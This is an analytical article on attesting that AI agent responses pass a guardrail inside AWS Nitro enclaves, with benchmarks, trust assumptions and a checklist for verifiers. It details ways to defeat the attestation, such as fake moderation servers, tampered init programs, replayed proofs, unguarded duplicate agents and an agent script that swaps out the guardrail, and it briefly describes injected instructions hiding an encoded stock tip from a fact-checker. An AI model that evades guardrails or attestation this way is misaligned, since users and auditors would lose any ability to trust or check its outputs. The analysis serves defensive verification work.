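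Because the guardrail sits between the agent and its model, it can check actions as well as text. Suppose a user asks ALICE's assistant to buy a hundred shares. OpenClaw passes the request to the model, and the model replies with an instruction to call the trading tool. That reply goes through the local server, so the guardrail can block the purchase. If the purchase goes ahead, the tool's result appears in OpenClaw's next request to the model, where the guardrail can check it too. The guardrail would miss any action that OpenClaw took without consulting the model.

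Jin and colleagues turned off streaming, which shows a reply while the model is still writing it, because a complete reply is easier to check. They note that guardrails designed for streaming would also work with the system.

A second local server handles attestation by passing data to AWS's Nitro Secure Module and returning the signed document. In this build, the field for attached data holds at most 512 bytes, so the document contains a hash of the answer instead of the answer.

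In the general design, every response comes with a fresh document. The Telegram version instead gives OpenClaw attestation as a skill, which it can use when a user asks for proof or when a question seems important. In the paper's example, a user with $20,000 in savings asks whether to invest it all in a newly launched crypto token, and adds "Attest your answer." The agent drafts a reply advising against it and passes the draft to the attestation server in a tool call. Because the tool call came from the model through the local server, the guardrail has already checked the draft. The user can then type %attest% to get the full document, which is 6,484 characters long. The local server inserts it directly into the chat, so the model cannot miscopy it. This version hashes only the answer, not the question.

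### Tampering tests

To test the implementation, Jin and colleagues tampered with it in three ways. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation document in 100, and the response shown to the user in another 100. Verification correctly failed every time, because the changed code produced the wrong measurement, the changed document had an invalid signature, and the changed response no longer matched its hash.

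Sahara AI correctly reports that "Every simulated attack was caught". Hashes and signatures are designed to detect the changes tested, so a miss would have pointed to a bug in the prototype. The three tests do not cover what a determined cheater would do, which is to leave the code, the document and the response unchanged. For example, ALICE might run the genuine wrapper but send its requests for a safety verdict to a fake server that approves everything.

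### Delay and cost

Jin and colleagues tested the speed of two guardrails, comparing the time each step took in the enclave with the time it took in an ordinary deployment. Llama Guard 3 checked examples from ToxicChat, a dataset of real conversations between users and a chatbot, and Loki checked answers to factual questions from the FacTool-KBQA dataset.

| Step | In the enclave (ms) | Without a TEE (ms) | Increase |
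|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat: Llama Guard 3 check | 546.7 ± 223.2 | 421.2 ± 246.7 | 29.7% |
| ToxicChat: writing the response | 2,828 ± 1,663 | 2,050 ± 531 | 38.0% |
| FacTool-KBQA: Loki check | 20,408 ± 12,115 | 15,964 ± 9,582 | 27.8% |
| FacTool-KBQA: writing the response | 2,408 ± 729 | 1,930 ± 472 | 24.8% |
| Creating the attestation document | 97.8 ± 4.2 | – | – |
| Checking the document (user's side) | 5.1 ± 0.0 | – | – |

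The paper and the company both report an average overhead of 34%. That matches the mean of the two ToxicChat rows, but the mean of all four rows is 30%. Neither average is very reliable, because the times vary widely. In the ToxicChat test, writing the response took 778 milliseconds longer in the enclave, but individual times there varied by more than twice that.

The delay in a single chat turn is more useful to a developer than a percentage. Assuming that the steps run one after another, a turn with one Llama Guard check takes longer by

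(2,828 + 546.7 + 97.8) − (2,050 + 421.2) ≈ 1,001 ms

or about one second. If Llama Guard checks the question and the answer separately, the second check adds another 0.13 seconds. With Loki the difference is

(2,408 + 20,408 + 97.8) − (1,930 + 15,964) ≈ 5,020 ms

so the user waits about 23 seconds instead of 18. Without streaming, nothing appears on the screen in the meantime. But most of the wait comes from checking the facts and not from proving that the check took place.

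Jin and colleagues attribute the slowdown to encryption and to the network proxies inside the enclave. If so, the delay should depend mainly on how many outside calls the agent makes. GPT-5.1 runs on the same remote machines either way, so a response that takes a minute to generate should not take 38% longer because the request came from an enclave.

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) also provides evidence that a TEE can relay model calls with less delay. Sending requests to five commercial models through a relay in a TEE added between 3 and 170 milliseconds. A call to GPT-4o, for example, took 2,290 milliseconds through the relay and 2,180 without it. The comparison with proof-of-guardrail is rough, because the relay only forwarded messages, while the proof-of-guardrail enclave ran a whole agent on different hardware. Still, Jin describes the guardrail software as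 a research prototype, and a production version could probably be faster.

The price difference looks worse than the delay. The m5.xlarge server in the tests costs $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a t3.micro, a small server that can run OpenClaw without a TEE for $0.0104 an hour. Jin and colleagues explain that the enclave needs a larger machine because everything in it, including its operating system, has to fit in memory. AWS does not charge extra for enclaves, but it does not allow them on t3 servers, and it requires at least four virtual processors on machines with Intel or AMD chips. It requires only two on machines with its own Graviton chips, so switching to those might lower a developer's bill.

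The absolute costs are small. Over a 730-hour month, the larger server costs about $140 and the smaller one about $8. If ALICE's assistant gave a thousand answers a day, the larger server would cost just under half a cent per answer, and less if it could handle more traffic. That is probably acceptable for a company that sells financial advice, but it may deter a hobbyist who runs a free Telegram bot.

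### Whom the user still has to trust

The proof relies on AWS, whose Nitro hypervisor measures the program. According to AWS, the hypervisor also generates and signs the attestation document, so a compromised hypervisor could sign one for a program it never loaded. With Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), a technology that protects whole virtual machines, the certificate chain leads to Intel instead. Users who distrust cloud companies might prefer TDX, but they would have to trust Intel.

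Users also have to trust the wrapper's code. It is public, but someone competent has to read it and confirm that the agent cannot bypass the guardrail.

The wrapper also depends on outside services. Jin and colleagues point out that the public code specifies which services it calls and what it sends them, but users must still decide whether to trust those services.

That decision is easier for the agent's model than for the guardrail's. If somebody secretly replaced GPT-5.1 with a cheaper model, the answers might get worse, but the guardrail would still check them. Replacing Llama Guard with a program that always returns "safe" would make the guardrail useless, yet every proof would remain valid.

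### A safety model outside the enclave

The wrapper called Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, so the model ran outside the enclave. AWS measured only the code that sends the request and acts on the verdict. A valid proof therefore shows that the wrapper requested a verdict from OpenRouter and applied it, but not that Llama Guard's weights produced it.

OpenRouter's routing widens this gap. OpenRouter's *Llama Guard 3 8B* (2025) says the company sends requests to the "best providers" for the model, with fallbacks if one is unavailable. By default, according to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, it picks a provider for each request at random, favoring those that do well on price, speed and reliability. Providers may run open models at different levels of precision, and the default routing includes all of these levels. A borderline text sent twice could therefore go to two providers running slightly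 different versions of Llama Guard, and it might pass one and fail the other.

A developer can reduce this variation with requests that name the only providers OpenRouter may use, set the precision and rule out fallbacks. If these settings are in the wrapper's code, m covers them and users can read them. But users still have to trust OpenRouter to follow them and the provider to run the model it advertises.

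Some settings are also outside the measured code. OpenRouter lets customers restrict providers for their whole account, and if those restrictions leave no provider for a request, the request fails with an error. If the wrapper used ALICE's account, ALICE could block every provider of Llama Guard without changing the measured program. Each check would then fail, and a wrapper that fails open would release every answer unchecked and still produce a valid proof.

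Loki has the same weakness in more places, because it uses a language model as well as web search. A guardrail made only of ordinary code does not have this weakness. For example, if the wrapper contains a rule that blocks any transfer above $100, m covers the whole rule, and no outside company takes part in the decision.

### Proving where the verdict came from

The easiest improvement is to make sure that the wrapper connects to the real service. Its requests leave the enclave through the parent instance, where ALICE could redirect them to its own server. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind secure websites, guards against this by requiring the server to present a certificate for its name. With certificate pinning, the wrapper accepts only a particular certificate or key specified in its code. Jin and colleagues suggest both measures. AWS says that developers must include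 a service's certificates when they build the enclave image, so m covers them too. If ALICE swapped in a certificate for its fake server, verification would fail.

Whenever a service renews a pinned certificate, the developer has to build a new image and publish a new reference value. More importantly, pinning identifies the server but not the model behind it. It blocks ALICE's fake server, but it doesn't stop a genuine provider from secretly running a cheaper model in place of Llama Guard.

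Notarized transcripts provide similar evidence without requiring the developer to use an enclave. In the method that Grigor and colleagues tested, the developer's computer and an independent notary jointly operate the TLS connection to a service. Neither can complete the connection alone, and only the developer's computer sees the text. At the end, the notary signs a commitment to the conversation, and the developer can reveal parts of it, such as the answer and the verdict, while hiding passwords and private prompts.

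This approach replaces trust in the TEE with trust in the notary, who could help a dishonest developer forge a transcript. Grigor and colleagues suggest splitting the notary's job among several organizations or running the notary in a TEE. With either a notary or a TEE relay, the user still has to trust the service at the other end, and the researchers' framework assumes that this service behaves correctly.

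Notarization also takes time. In their tests, a first message to an eight-billion-parameter Mistral model took 1,590 milliseconds with a notary and 901 without. The 32nd message in a conversation took about six seconds, because each request contains the whole conversation. A safety check on one short answer should be closer to the first message, so notarizing it might add around 0.7 seconds.

A notary would add little to ALICE if ALICE's wrapper already ran in an enclave and pinned the service's certificate. It would be more useful to a developer who has no enclave and wants to show that an outside moderation service approved an answer. But that developer chooses which calls to notarize, and could show that the service approved the final answer even if nothing checked the agent's tool use.

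### Running the safety model on protected GPUs

To prove that Llama Guard itself gave the verdict, the developer has to run it in protected hardware too. The server in the experiments, an m5.xlarge, was too small for this. Llama Guard's eight billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, which is about all the memory the server has. Models of this size normally run on graphics processors (GPUs), and some recent NVIDIA GPUs have a confidential computing mode that extends the protected area to include them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this works with Intel TDX. TDX measures the virtual machine, the GPU supplies a signed report on itself, and the hardware encrypts the data that travels between them.

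NVIDIA says that this check normally happens once, when the machine starts, so it does not slow down individual requests. In a guardrail service, the wrapper could verify the GPU machine at the start and then send it texts over an encrypted connection. The wrapper's own document would still cover each response. Because the code that verifies the GPU machine is part of f, users could also confirm that the wrapper required the check.

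A GPU's report does not by itself identify the model. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists checks on the records for the GPU's driver and firmware. To cover the weights, the developer can put their expected hash in the measured program and have the program load only a file that matches it. Llama Guard's weights are public, so anyone can download them and compute the same hash.

The slowdown depends heavily on the software. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found that confidential mode increased the average time per request by 21% for a seven-billion-parameter model. On the newer B200 GPU, Asad and Grunseid measured a 34–39% loss of throughput for an eight-billion-parameter model with standard software. The main cause was idle GPU time rather than the encryption itself, because in confidential mode the software had to wait for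 each new piece of text to be copied out of the GPU before continuing. After patches that let copying and computing overlap again, the loss on a 72-billion-parameter model was below 1% in most tests and 6.5% in the worst case.

Safety checks may fall at the high-overhead end of this range, because a guardrail that checks one chat message at a time has short inputs and small batches. *EnclaveX* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, the model from which Meta developed Llama Guard 3, on a protected H200 GPU. The overhead was high for short inputs and small batches and fell as both grew.

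Even if the whole 0.42 seconds of a Llama Guard check were computing time, a 21% increase would add less than a tenth of a second, which the user would barely notice. The main obstacle for a small developer is the price of the hardware. The Google Cloud machine that Wang and colleagues used has an H100 GPU, 26 virtual processors and 234 gigabytes of memory, far more than one Telegram bot needs. By contrast, OpenRouter lists Llama Guard 3 at two cents per million input tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), so checking a 500-token answer costs about a thousandth of a cent. Several developers could share one protected machine, since they would all use the same safety model and code.

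ALICE could run the Loki fact-checker's language model on a protected GPU and prove which weights it used, but the evidence for each verdict would still come from a search engine that neither ALICE nor the user controls.

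## Checking the proof attached to a response

A user who asks ALICE for proof receives an answer and a long block of encoded data. A computer can check the block almost instantly, but the reliability of the result depends on which comparisons the checking program makes. The published instructions for the prototype omit some important comparisons.

### Inside an attestation document

The block decodes to a signed record. AWS specifies nine fields for it, three of them optional.

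| Field | Content | Use to the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| module_id | An identifier for the Nitro module that issued the document | Usually none |
| timestamp | The time of creation, in milliseconds since the start of 1970 | Shows how old the proof is |
| digest | The hash function behind the measurements, SHA-384 | Needed to recompute them |
| pcrs | The measurements of the enclave | Must equal the reference values |
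| certificate | The certificate for the key that signed the document | Verifies the signature |
| cabundle | The certificates that link that key to AWS's root | Completes the chain |
| public_key (optional) | A key for encrypting data to the enclave | Allows private messages |
| user_data (optional) | Data from the program, here a hash of the response | Must equal the user's own hash |
| nonce (optional) | A random number from the verifier | Must equal the number sent |

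The user checks the signature first, because without a valid signature ALICE could have written every other field. The cabundle field begins with a root certificate, but the user should not rely on that copy, because ALICE could create its own root certificate named "aws.nitro-enclaves" and use it to sign a chain of fake certificates. The user needs a separate copy from AWS with the published fingerprint, which begins 64:1A:03:21.

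AWS also requires the current date to fall within every certificate's validity period. It tells verifiers to turn off revocation lists, which name certificates that an issuer has canceled early, so only expiry would stop a stolen key from passing this check. A genuine document that a user has saved will also fail if the user checks it after a certificate has expired. An auditor could test the certificates against the document's own date instead, but would then want other evidence that the document existed at that time.

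The timestamp is easy to overlook. The demo page by Jin and colleagues shows a sample document with the timestamp 1730461696000, which is 11:48 UTC on November 1, 2024, about 16 months before they published the system. The sample's digest also appears in their paper, next to a different answer. The sample evidently only illustrates the format, and a careful verifier would reject it.

### What PCR2 leaves out

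Nitro stores its measurements in platform configuration registers, or PCRs. PCR0 covers the whole enclave image, PCR1 the operating system and start-up files, and PCR2 the application. Trail of Bits gives the formulas, which in simplified notation are

PCR0 = H(z ‖ H(K ‖ C ‖ R₀ ‖ R₁))

PCR1 = H(z ‖ H(K ‖ C ‖ R₀))

PCR2 = H(z ‖ H(R₁))

Here H is SHA-384, ‖ joins pieces of data end to end, and z is 48 zero bytes. K is the Linux kernel, C is the list of settings the kernel receives at start-up, and R₀ is an archive containing "init", the program that starts everything else. R₁ is the archive of application files. In ALICE's image, R₁ would contain OpenClaw, the guardrail and the script that launches them.

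If ALICE edits the fact-checker, R₁ changes, and so do PCR0 and PCR2. The demo page tells users to compare only PCR2, which is enough to catch that edit. But PCR2 does not depend on K, C or R₀. AWS's build tool takes the kernel and the init program from a folder on the developer's server, where ALICE can replace them. A modified init program could leave the application files in place, never start the guardrail, and request an attestation document for any text ALICE chose. AWS would sign the document and PCR2 would match, but PCR0 and PCR1 would not.

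This attack would defeat the proof completely without breaking Nitro, but comparing PCR0 stops it. Trail of Bits recommends checking PCR1 and PCR2 as well, because the PCR0 formula joins the sections without marking where each one ends. Moving bytes from the start of R₁ to the end of R₀ would therefore leave PCR0 unchanged. In 2024 Trail of Bits knew of no way to exploit this, but the two extra comparisons take almost no work.

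A verifier also has to reject measurements that are all zeros. According to AWS, enclaves started in debug mode produce these measurements, and AWS still signs the documents that contain them.

Another register, PCR8, identifies the certificate that the developer used to sign the image. A verifier that accepted any image with ALICE's PCR8 would not need a new reference value for each update. That is convenient for a company checking its own enclaves, but useless against ALICE, which could sign an image without a fact-checker.

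### Where the reference value comes from

If ALICE sends the expected PCR0 along with its answer, it can send the value for a program that has no guardrail. The user has to get the value some other way.

A verifier can compute the expected measurement from an image file that the developer has released. A match with the attestation document shows that the enclave is running that file, but someone still has to examine the file's contents to find out whether it contains the published guardrail. With a reproducible build, anyone who follows the build instructions gets the same measurement, so an outsider can instead read the source code, build the image themselves, and check that its measurement matches the one in the document.

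Sequence, a company that makes software for blockchain wallets, publishes instructions for doing this with one of its Nitro images. The user builds version 1.1.1 with a single command and compares the resulting PCR0, which begins 77541a3d, with the value noted earlier. Sequence warns that the image file's checksum can differ between builds of the same code, but PCR0 stays the same. The checksum probably differs because the file also contains build information, which Nitro does not measure.

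Reproducing an image can be harder than this. Trail of Bits compared the start-up components that AWS installs on a server with the copies in AWS's public repository and with versions built from source. The init program had three different hashes, and so did the driver that requests attestation documents. The differences may be harmless, but a user who rebuilt the image with another copy would get a different PCR0 and would have to examine the files to rule out a malicious change. A developer who wants outsiders to reproduce a build therefore has to specify the exact start-up components as well as the application code.

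AWS's command for describing an image file does not interpret the file exactly as the hypervisor does, so the two could produce different measurements for a maliciously constructed file. Trail of Bits advises users to build the image themselves, or to run it and get the measurements from the hypervisor.

Each version of the guardrail needs its own reference values. The demo page gives an expected PCR2 beginning 998908e2, but the conversation in the paper has one beginning 5760ec66. The two probably come from different builds. A user who checked the paper's conversation against the page would see the check fail and couldn't tell whether the guardrail had been updated or tampered with.

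The developer can add the measurement of each release, with its version number and source code, to a public log that nobody can edit without anyone noticing. Otherwise, ALICE could give a journalist the measurement of the honest program and give everyone else the measurement of a weakened one. The log would force ALICE to publish the weakened program's measurement where the journalist could see it too.

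Such logs usually arrange their entries in a Merkle tree. The log hashes each entry, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left. Changing any entry changes the final hash. To prove that an entry is in a log of a million, the operator has to supply only about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Independent witnesses sign the final hash as the log grows, which makes it hard for the operator to show different versions of the log to different people.

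Few people who want investment advice will compile a Linux image to check the guardrail themselves. A security firm or a group of volunteers would probably rebuild a popular guardrail and publish the resulting values, and an app would compare them with the values in the proof. The user would then have to trust that group as well as AWS, although anyone who doubted its work could repeat it.

### Hashing the answer on the screen

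If the signature and measurements are valid, the document shows that the genuine wrapper attached a certain hash. The user still has to check that it is the hash of the answer they received.

Jin and colleagues print a Telegram conversation about investing $20,000 in a crypto token in which the displayed answer differs from the text in the proof. The displayed answer begins "No. You should not put the entire $20,000". According to the agent's message, the attestation document covers "the exact response above", with a digest beginning 27d0dff5. But when the user requests the full proof, the text supplied with it begins "No. Do not put the whole". The paper prints only these first words, so readers cannot recompute the digest. If the digest was computed from the text in the proof, the displayed answer fails the check.

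The explanation is probably innocent. In this version of the system, the model writes its answer twice, first as input to the attestation tool and then for the user, and it may have reworded the answer the second time. Both texts went through the guardrail and both advise against the investment, but the proof covers only the text that went to the tool.

The demo page tells users to hash the response text that arrives with the document and compare the result with the signed digest. This tests only whether the two parts of the proof agree, so it would succeed even if ALICE displayed "Absolutely! Buy now" above a proof of some cautious answer. To detect the mismatch, the user has to hash the text on the screen instead. The line "tee_verified: true" in the agent's message is not evidence either, since any program can print those words.

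The user has to hash exactly the same characters that the wrapper hashed. The instructions in the agent's message are to hash "the exact JSON" for the response (JSON is a common format for structured data), but the instructions on the demo page are to hash the response text. These give different hashes for the same answer, because the JSON adds a label, brackets and quotation marks. The check would also fail if a chat platform changed straight quotation marks to curly ones. In *AEX*, Guan (2026) proposes a way for model services to sign their responses that avoids some of these problems. Both sides convert the data to a standard form of JSON before hashing it, so differences in spacing or field order don't change the hash.

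Once both sides agree on the format, the check catches any change to the answer after it leaves the enclave. For example, ALICE could run an honest agent in the enclave and have an ordinary server add "but ALICE stock is the exception" to every answer. Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, considers this the gap most likely to arise in practice when a company runs an attested model, because every signature remains valid while users receive an altered answer. Hashing the displayed answer reveals the addition. A developer who needs to format or translate answers should do so inside the enclave, before the wrapper computes the hash.

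Answers that appear piece by piece need a slightly different method. Guan's protocol numbers the pieces and links their hashes in a chain:

cᵢ = Hash(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Hash(i ‖ pieceᵢ))

The first value, c₀, depends on the user's request, and the service signs the last value. The full version also adds fixed labels before hashing. If ALICE dropped a final piece that read "but you could lose everything", the user's chain would not end at the signed value.

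### A true proof under the wrong question

The Telegram version hashes only the response, so ALICE can present an honest answer to one question as the answer to another.

For example, a user asks, "Should I move my savings into ALICE stock?" ALICE instead asks its guarded agent whether people should keep an emergency fund, gets the reply "Yes, most advisers recommend it," and shows that reply to the user. The signature, the measurements and the response hash are all correct, and the fact-checker correctly approved the sentence.

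With the full commitment d = Hash(x, r), the user puts their own question into the hash and gets a different result from the one ALICE got for the question about emergency funds. In a longer conversation, x must also include the earlier messages. Otherwise ALICE could place an invented discussion of emergency funds before the user's "So should I do it?"

The hashed text must also mark where the question ends and the answer begins. Suppose the wrapper joined "What is your advice?" to "Never buy ALICE stock." without marking the boundary. Someone could later move "Never" to the end of the question, and the hash would stay the same. The user would remember what they had asked, but a regulator reading the exchange later might not know it had been changed. Recording the length of each text before joining them prevents this.

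Services often add data, such as a tracking number, to a request on its way to the model. Guan lets the user's software choose whether the signature covers the whole request, everything except named fields, or only named fields. With the last option, the commitment also records which of the named fields were absent, so a server along the way cannot add one without detection. None of these options reveals ALICE's private system prompt. The user cannot hash instructions they have not seen, so x can cover only their side of the exchange.

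### Old proofs and fresh numbers

Binding a proof to the question does not stop ALICE from reusing it, because many people ask the same question. Suppose the guarded agent gives an accurate and favorable answer about ALICE stock in January, and ALICE reports heavy losses in March. ALICE could keep sending the January answer, with its genuine proof, to anyone who asks the question in the same words.

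If the user accepts any proof from the same day, the timestamp would expose a two-month-old proof but not one made an hour before the bad news. A nonce is more precise, because ALICE could not have obtained a document containing the number before the user's software sent that number with the question. The sample document on the demo page does not include a nonce.

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), a proposed standard format for signed records of AI responses, requires a nonce to have at least 64 bits of randomness. The nonce must also come from whoever checks the record, because a number chosen by the developer's program does not prove freshness. For the same reason, a nonce is little help to an auditor who did not choose it and examines the record a year later.

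A nonce does not limit how many answers ALICE can generate to one question. ALICE could submit the same question and nonce fifty times and forward the answer most favorable to its stock. All fifty would have passed the guardrail. The wrapper could refuse to use a nonce twice, but restarting the enclave would clear its list of used nonces. Encrypting messages between the user and the enclave would help more, since ALICE could not read the answers it was choosing from. The public_key field could support this, and Jin lists end-to-end encryption as future work on the prototype. Encryption would be difficult in an ordinary Telegram chat, where the developer's account relays readable messages.

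### Covering every response

ALICE is supposed to guarantee that each response passes through a guardrail, but each document covers only one response, and the Telegram version does not create a document for every response.

ALICE could therefore run two copies of its assistant, one with the guardrail and one without. Software would send questions containing the word "attest" to the guarded copy and all others to the unguarded copy. Every proof that a user requested would be genuine. Nagaraj analyzes a similar scheme in which a company reports on one model while serving users partly from another.

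Asking for proof after the answer arrives makes this harder, because ALICE needs a document for text the unguarded copy has already sent, and the fact-checker may stop the guarded copy from repeating it. But ALICE could attest to a milder version and blame the difference on rewording. A user who has seen the paper's Telegram example might well accept that excuse.

The obvious remedy is to attach a proof to every response, as the general design of proof-of-guardrail does, but this helps only if users reject responses without one. The extra delay is barely noticeable, and at the proof length in the Telegram example, a thousand proofs a day would take up only about 6.5 megabytes.

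Users therefore need software that automatically rejects unsigned answers. Nagaraj's argument that attestation exposes a hidden model depends on the receiving side doing this, not merely being able to notice unsigned outputs. Guan's protocol lets the user's software mark attestation as required, in which case a service that cannot provide it should return an error. A dishonest service could ignore the requirement and send an answer anyway, which the software would still have to discard. Another company's agent or a dedicated app can do this easily, but a person on Telegram would have to check every message by hand, which most people won't do.

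Sequence numbers offer only limited protection. If the wrapper numbered each user's responses separately, a user who received numbers 14 and 16 would ask about 15. This could expose a developer who generated fifty answers and forwarded one. But answers from the unguarded copy have no numbers, so they leave no gap in the sequence. Tsyrulnikov's format treats the number as informational only, because the count starts again when the program restarts and a compromised program could write any number.

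A public log of proofs also can't reveal an answer that never had a proof, although it can show that nobody has altered or removed a recorded one. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) separates the question of whether each receipt is valid from the question of whether the set is complete. Figuera suggests using several independent logs and signed statements that a search returned every match. These measures make it harder to hide receipts that are already in a log, but they can't recover a receipt that nobody submitted.

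Publishing the hashes can also harm privacy, because someone who guesses a yes-or-no question could work out the answer from the log. As with the forecaster's prediction, adding secret random characters before hashing prevents this. The user then needs those characters to check the proof.

In Figuera's own system, Sello, the service that receives an agent's request, such as a stockbroker, signs a receipt, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a log. A user who had authorized ALICE's agent to trade from their account could use these receipts to match each trade with a guardrail proof. A trade without a proof would be evidence that the agent had acted outside the guardrail. This works only for actions that reach an outside service, and Figuera acknowledges that services currently have no reason to issue receipts.

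For an individual user, the most important remedy is rejecting any answer that lacks a valid proof. If their software does this, the guardrail ran on every answer they accept, whatever ALICE sends to other people. ALICE also promises to apply the guardrail to every response it sends to anyone, but no collection of valid proofs can establish this, because it can't rule out a second, unguarded account.

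### The Attested Inference Receipt

Each developer currently has to decide what to hash and how to package the result. Tsyrulnikov's proposal, published in July 2026, would give them a common format. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not an adopted standard, and it expires on January 6, 2027 unless somebody renews it.

A receipt covers one request to one model and has 16 required fields. The most important are hashes of the request and response, a hash of the model's files, the enclave's measurements and a hash of the platform's attestation document. Others include the time, a unique identifier, the sequence number and the version of the operator's policy. A nonce is optional, but a verifier that treats the receipt as proof from a TEE must either use one or keep a list of identifiers and reject repeats.

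The platform typically attests to the program once, at start-up. The program creates a signing key inside the enclave and puts the matching public key in the attestation document, which AWS signs. The program then signs its own receipts with the signing key. A verifier has to check each receipt's signature against the public key in the attestation document. Otherwise, it could accept a receipt that someone else signed with a key they created themselves.

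This arrangement is faster than asking AWS for a new document each time, and a receipt is typically smaller than one kilobyte. But AWS's signature then covers only the key, so the rest of the proof depends on the key staying secret. Anyone who stole it through a bug in the wrapper could use any computer to sign receipts for unguarded answers. If each response had a fresh document, an attacker would need continuing control of a genuine enclave. According to the draft, a receipt tied to a start-up document does not by itself show that a particular response was produced at a particular time. The time saved hardly seems worth the extra risk for a slow guardrail like Loki, but it might be for a busy service with a very fast filter.

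Tsyrulnikov explains what the fields in a receipt can prove. A user who has the request and response can recompute their hashes. The measurements count as evidence only after the verifier compares them with AWS's document. The time, the policy version and the label "production" are unverified values supplied by the program. The receipt also does not prove that the response is the model's output for that request, since a faulty program can sign hashes of unrelated texts. On a machine with a protected GPU, the receipt covers only the CPU side.

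The format also has no field for a guardrail or its verdict. The measurements would cover a guardrail inside the enclave, but they would not show whether it approved an answer or timed out. ALICE could not add a verdict field, because verifiers must reject receipts with unknown fields. It could instead include the verdict in the response data, which the response hash would cover.

### A checklist for the verifier

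The following steps assume an AWS Nitro document. For most users, an app would carry them out.

1. Before asking anything, get the reference values for PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2 from a reproducible build or a public log, and not from the developer's chat.
2. Send a fresh random nonce with the question.
3. Reject any answer that arrives without a proof.
4. Follow the certificate chain to a separately obtained copy of AWS's root certificate, check the dates, and verify the document's signature.
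5. Compare all three measurements with the reference values for the declared version, and reject any that are all zeros.
6. Confirm that the nonce is the one sent and that the timestamp is recent.
7. Hash the conversation as sent and the answer as displayed, in the declared format, and compare the result with the digest in the document.
8. If the program signs its own receipts, run steps 4 and 5 on the start-up document, confirm that it contains the receipt's signing key, and look for the nonce and hashes in the receipt.
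9. If the signed data includes the guardrail's verdict, confirm that it is an approval and not an error or a timeout.
10. Save the conversation, the nonce and the proof together, because a later dispute may require all three.

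## Keeping the agent secret without weakening the guardrail

Proof-of-guardrail keeps ALICE's agent secret by leaving it out of the measurement, so the proof covers only what ALICE makes public. Measuring the agent too would tell users little, because a hash identifies a program without describing it, and users could not see the agent itself. Imamura (2026) points out in *Attestable Audit* that a verifier who cannot see the measured program can confirm only that "something with this digest" is running.

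This matters little if the guardrail can contain whatever the agent does, as it is meant to, but it matters a great deal if the agent can tamper with the guardrail.

### An agent that can run commands

The agent and the guardrail share one enclave, and the platform measures the image only when it loads. If ALICE's secret agent includes a script, the script could wait until after start-up and replace the local server that applies the fact-checker with one that passes everything. It could also send its own text straight to the attestation server, which requests a signed document for whatever data it receives. Either way, ALICE would have a valid proof, with a genuine signature, the right measurement and a matching hash, for an answer that no guardrail had checked.

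Jin states that the assurance holds "assuming no arbitrary command execution inside the enclave". The same post lists stronger execution constraints as future work, so users can't assume that the prototype meets this condition.

An honest developer can have this problem too. If the agent has a tool for running commands, hidden instructions on a web page might cause it to run a harmful one. The model's replies pass through the guardrail, so the command would be checked, but its text might not reveal its purpose. For example, a fact-checker would find no false claim in a string of random-looking characters, even if the command decodes them into a stock tip and has it attested.

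### Admitting only prompts

Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the secret agent to "non-executable prompt artifacts", meaning text for the model to read. Text does nothing until a model acts on it, and the only model the agent can reach is behind the guardrail. ALICE could still load its spokesperson prompt, but the prompt could not switch off the fact-checker.

The restriction is not enough if the public program contains a tool that runs commands, because the secret prompt can include an instruction to use it. The wrapper has to leave such tools out or isolate them from the guardrail. Reviewers can at least look for these tools, since they are in public code.

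The prompt is also not fully secret. The agent sends it to GPT-5.1 with its requests, so the company that runs the model can read it. A TEE does not stop a user from coaxing the agent into repeating its instructions.

Admitting only prompts hardly limits ALICE, whose agent consists of a few pages of instructions. It is a much greater limitation for a developer whose main asset is code, such as a program that scores stocks by a private method. The developer could publish the program inside the wrapper and lose the secret, or keep it on its own server and let the agent call it over the network. If the program stayed on the server, the guardrail could inspect each request and result, and the program could not interfere with the enclave. This should work well for tools that only calculate or look things up. It is riskier for tools that act, because the program could sell the user's shares in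 response to what the guardrail sees as a request for a portfolio summary.

A third option is to let secret code into the protected machine but use hardware to separate it from the guardrail. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) note that ordinary protected virtual machines run all their code at the same privilege level, so a compromised agent can reach other code running there. Their system, Omega, uses a feature of AMD processors that divides one protected machine into several privilege levels. A small monitor runs at the highest level, the software that enforces policies runs below it, and the agents run at the lowest. The hardware stops the agents from accessing the memory of the levels above. The enforcement software intercepts each agent's tool calls and messages and checks them against a policy.

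Omega blocked a range of attacks from MCP-SecBench, a benchmark for the security of connections between agents and tools. Bodea and colleagues report that it matched the speed of ordinary deployments, whereas giving each agent its own protected machine made every start take about 18 seconds. A guardrail at the enforcement level could supervise secret code without being exposed to it. But ALICE would have to move from Nitro to AMD hardware, and users would still not know what the code was for.

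### Linking an audit to the agent that is running

Isolation limits what a secret agent can do, but users may also want to know whether it gives honest advice or speaks for the company. An auditor could examine the agent and publish the finding while keeping the agent secret. But the attestation document doesn't identify the agent, so ALICE could have an honest agent audited and then load one that speaks for the company.

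The wrapper could prevent this by hashing the agent as it loads:

h_A = Hash(A, s)

Here s is a secret random value that prevents guessing. The wrapper would put h_A next to the commitment d in the attestation document, where the two hashes would use 64 of the 512 bytes available. Imamura describes a similar arrangement for secret model weights behind a public server program. Users can trust the reported hash because they can check the code that computes it.

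An audit of h_A would then apply to the agent behind a particular response, but ALICE could no longer rewrite its prompt every day without a new audit each time.

### Test scores and training records for a secret model

A developer can prove how well a model did on a test while keeping the model secret. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where the developer will not reveal the model's weights and the auditor will not reveal the test, because a developer who knew the questions could cheat.

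An enclave starts from a public image, creates an encryption key and attests to it. After checking the attestation, the developer and the auditor each encrypt their material for the enclave. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which stops untrusted code from interfering with the rest of the program. It publishes a single overall score in a public log, signed together with hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. When users talk to the model, another enclave loads the model only if its hash matches the audited one. Each response comes with a document that ties it to the prompt, the model and the score.

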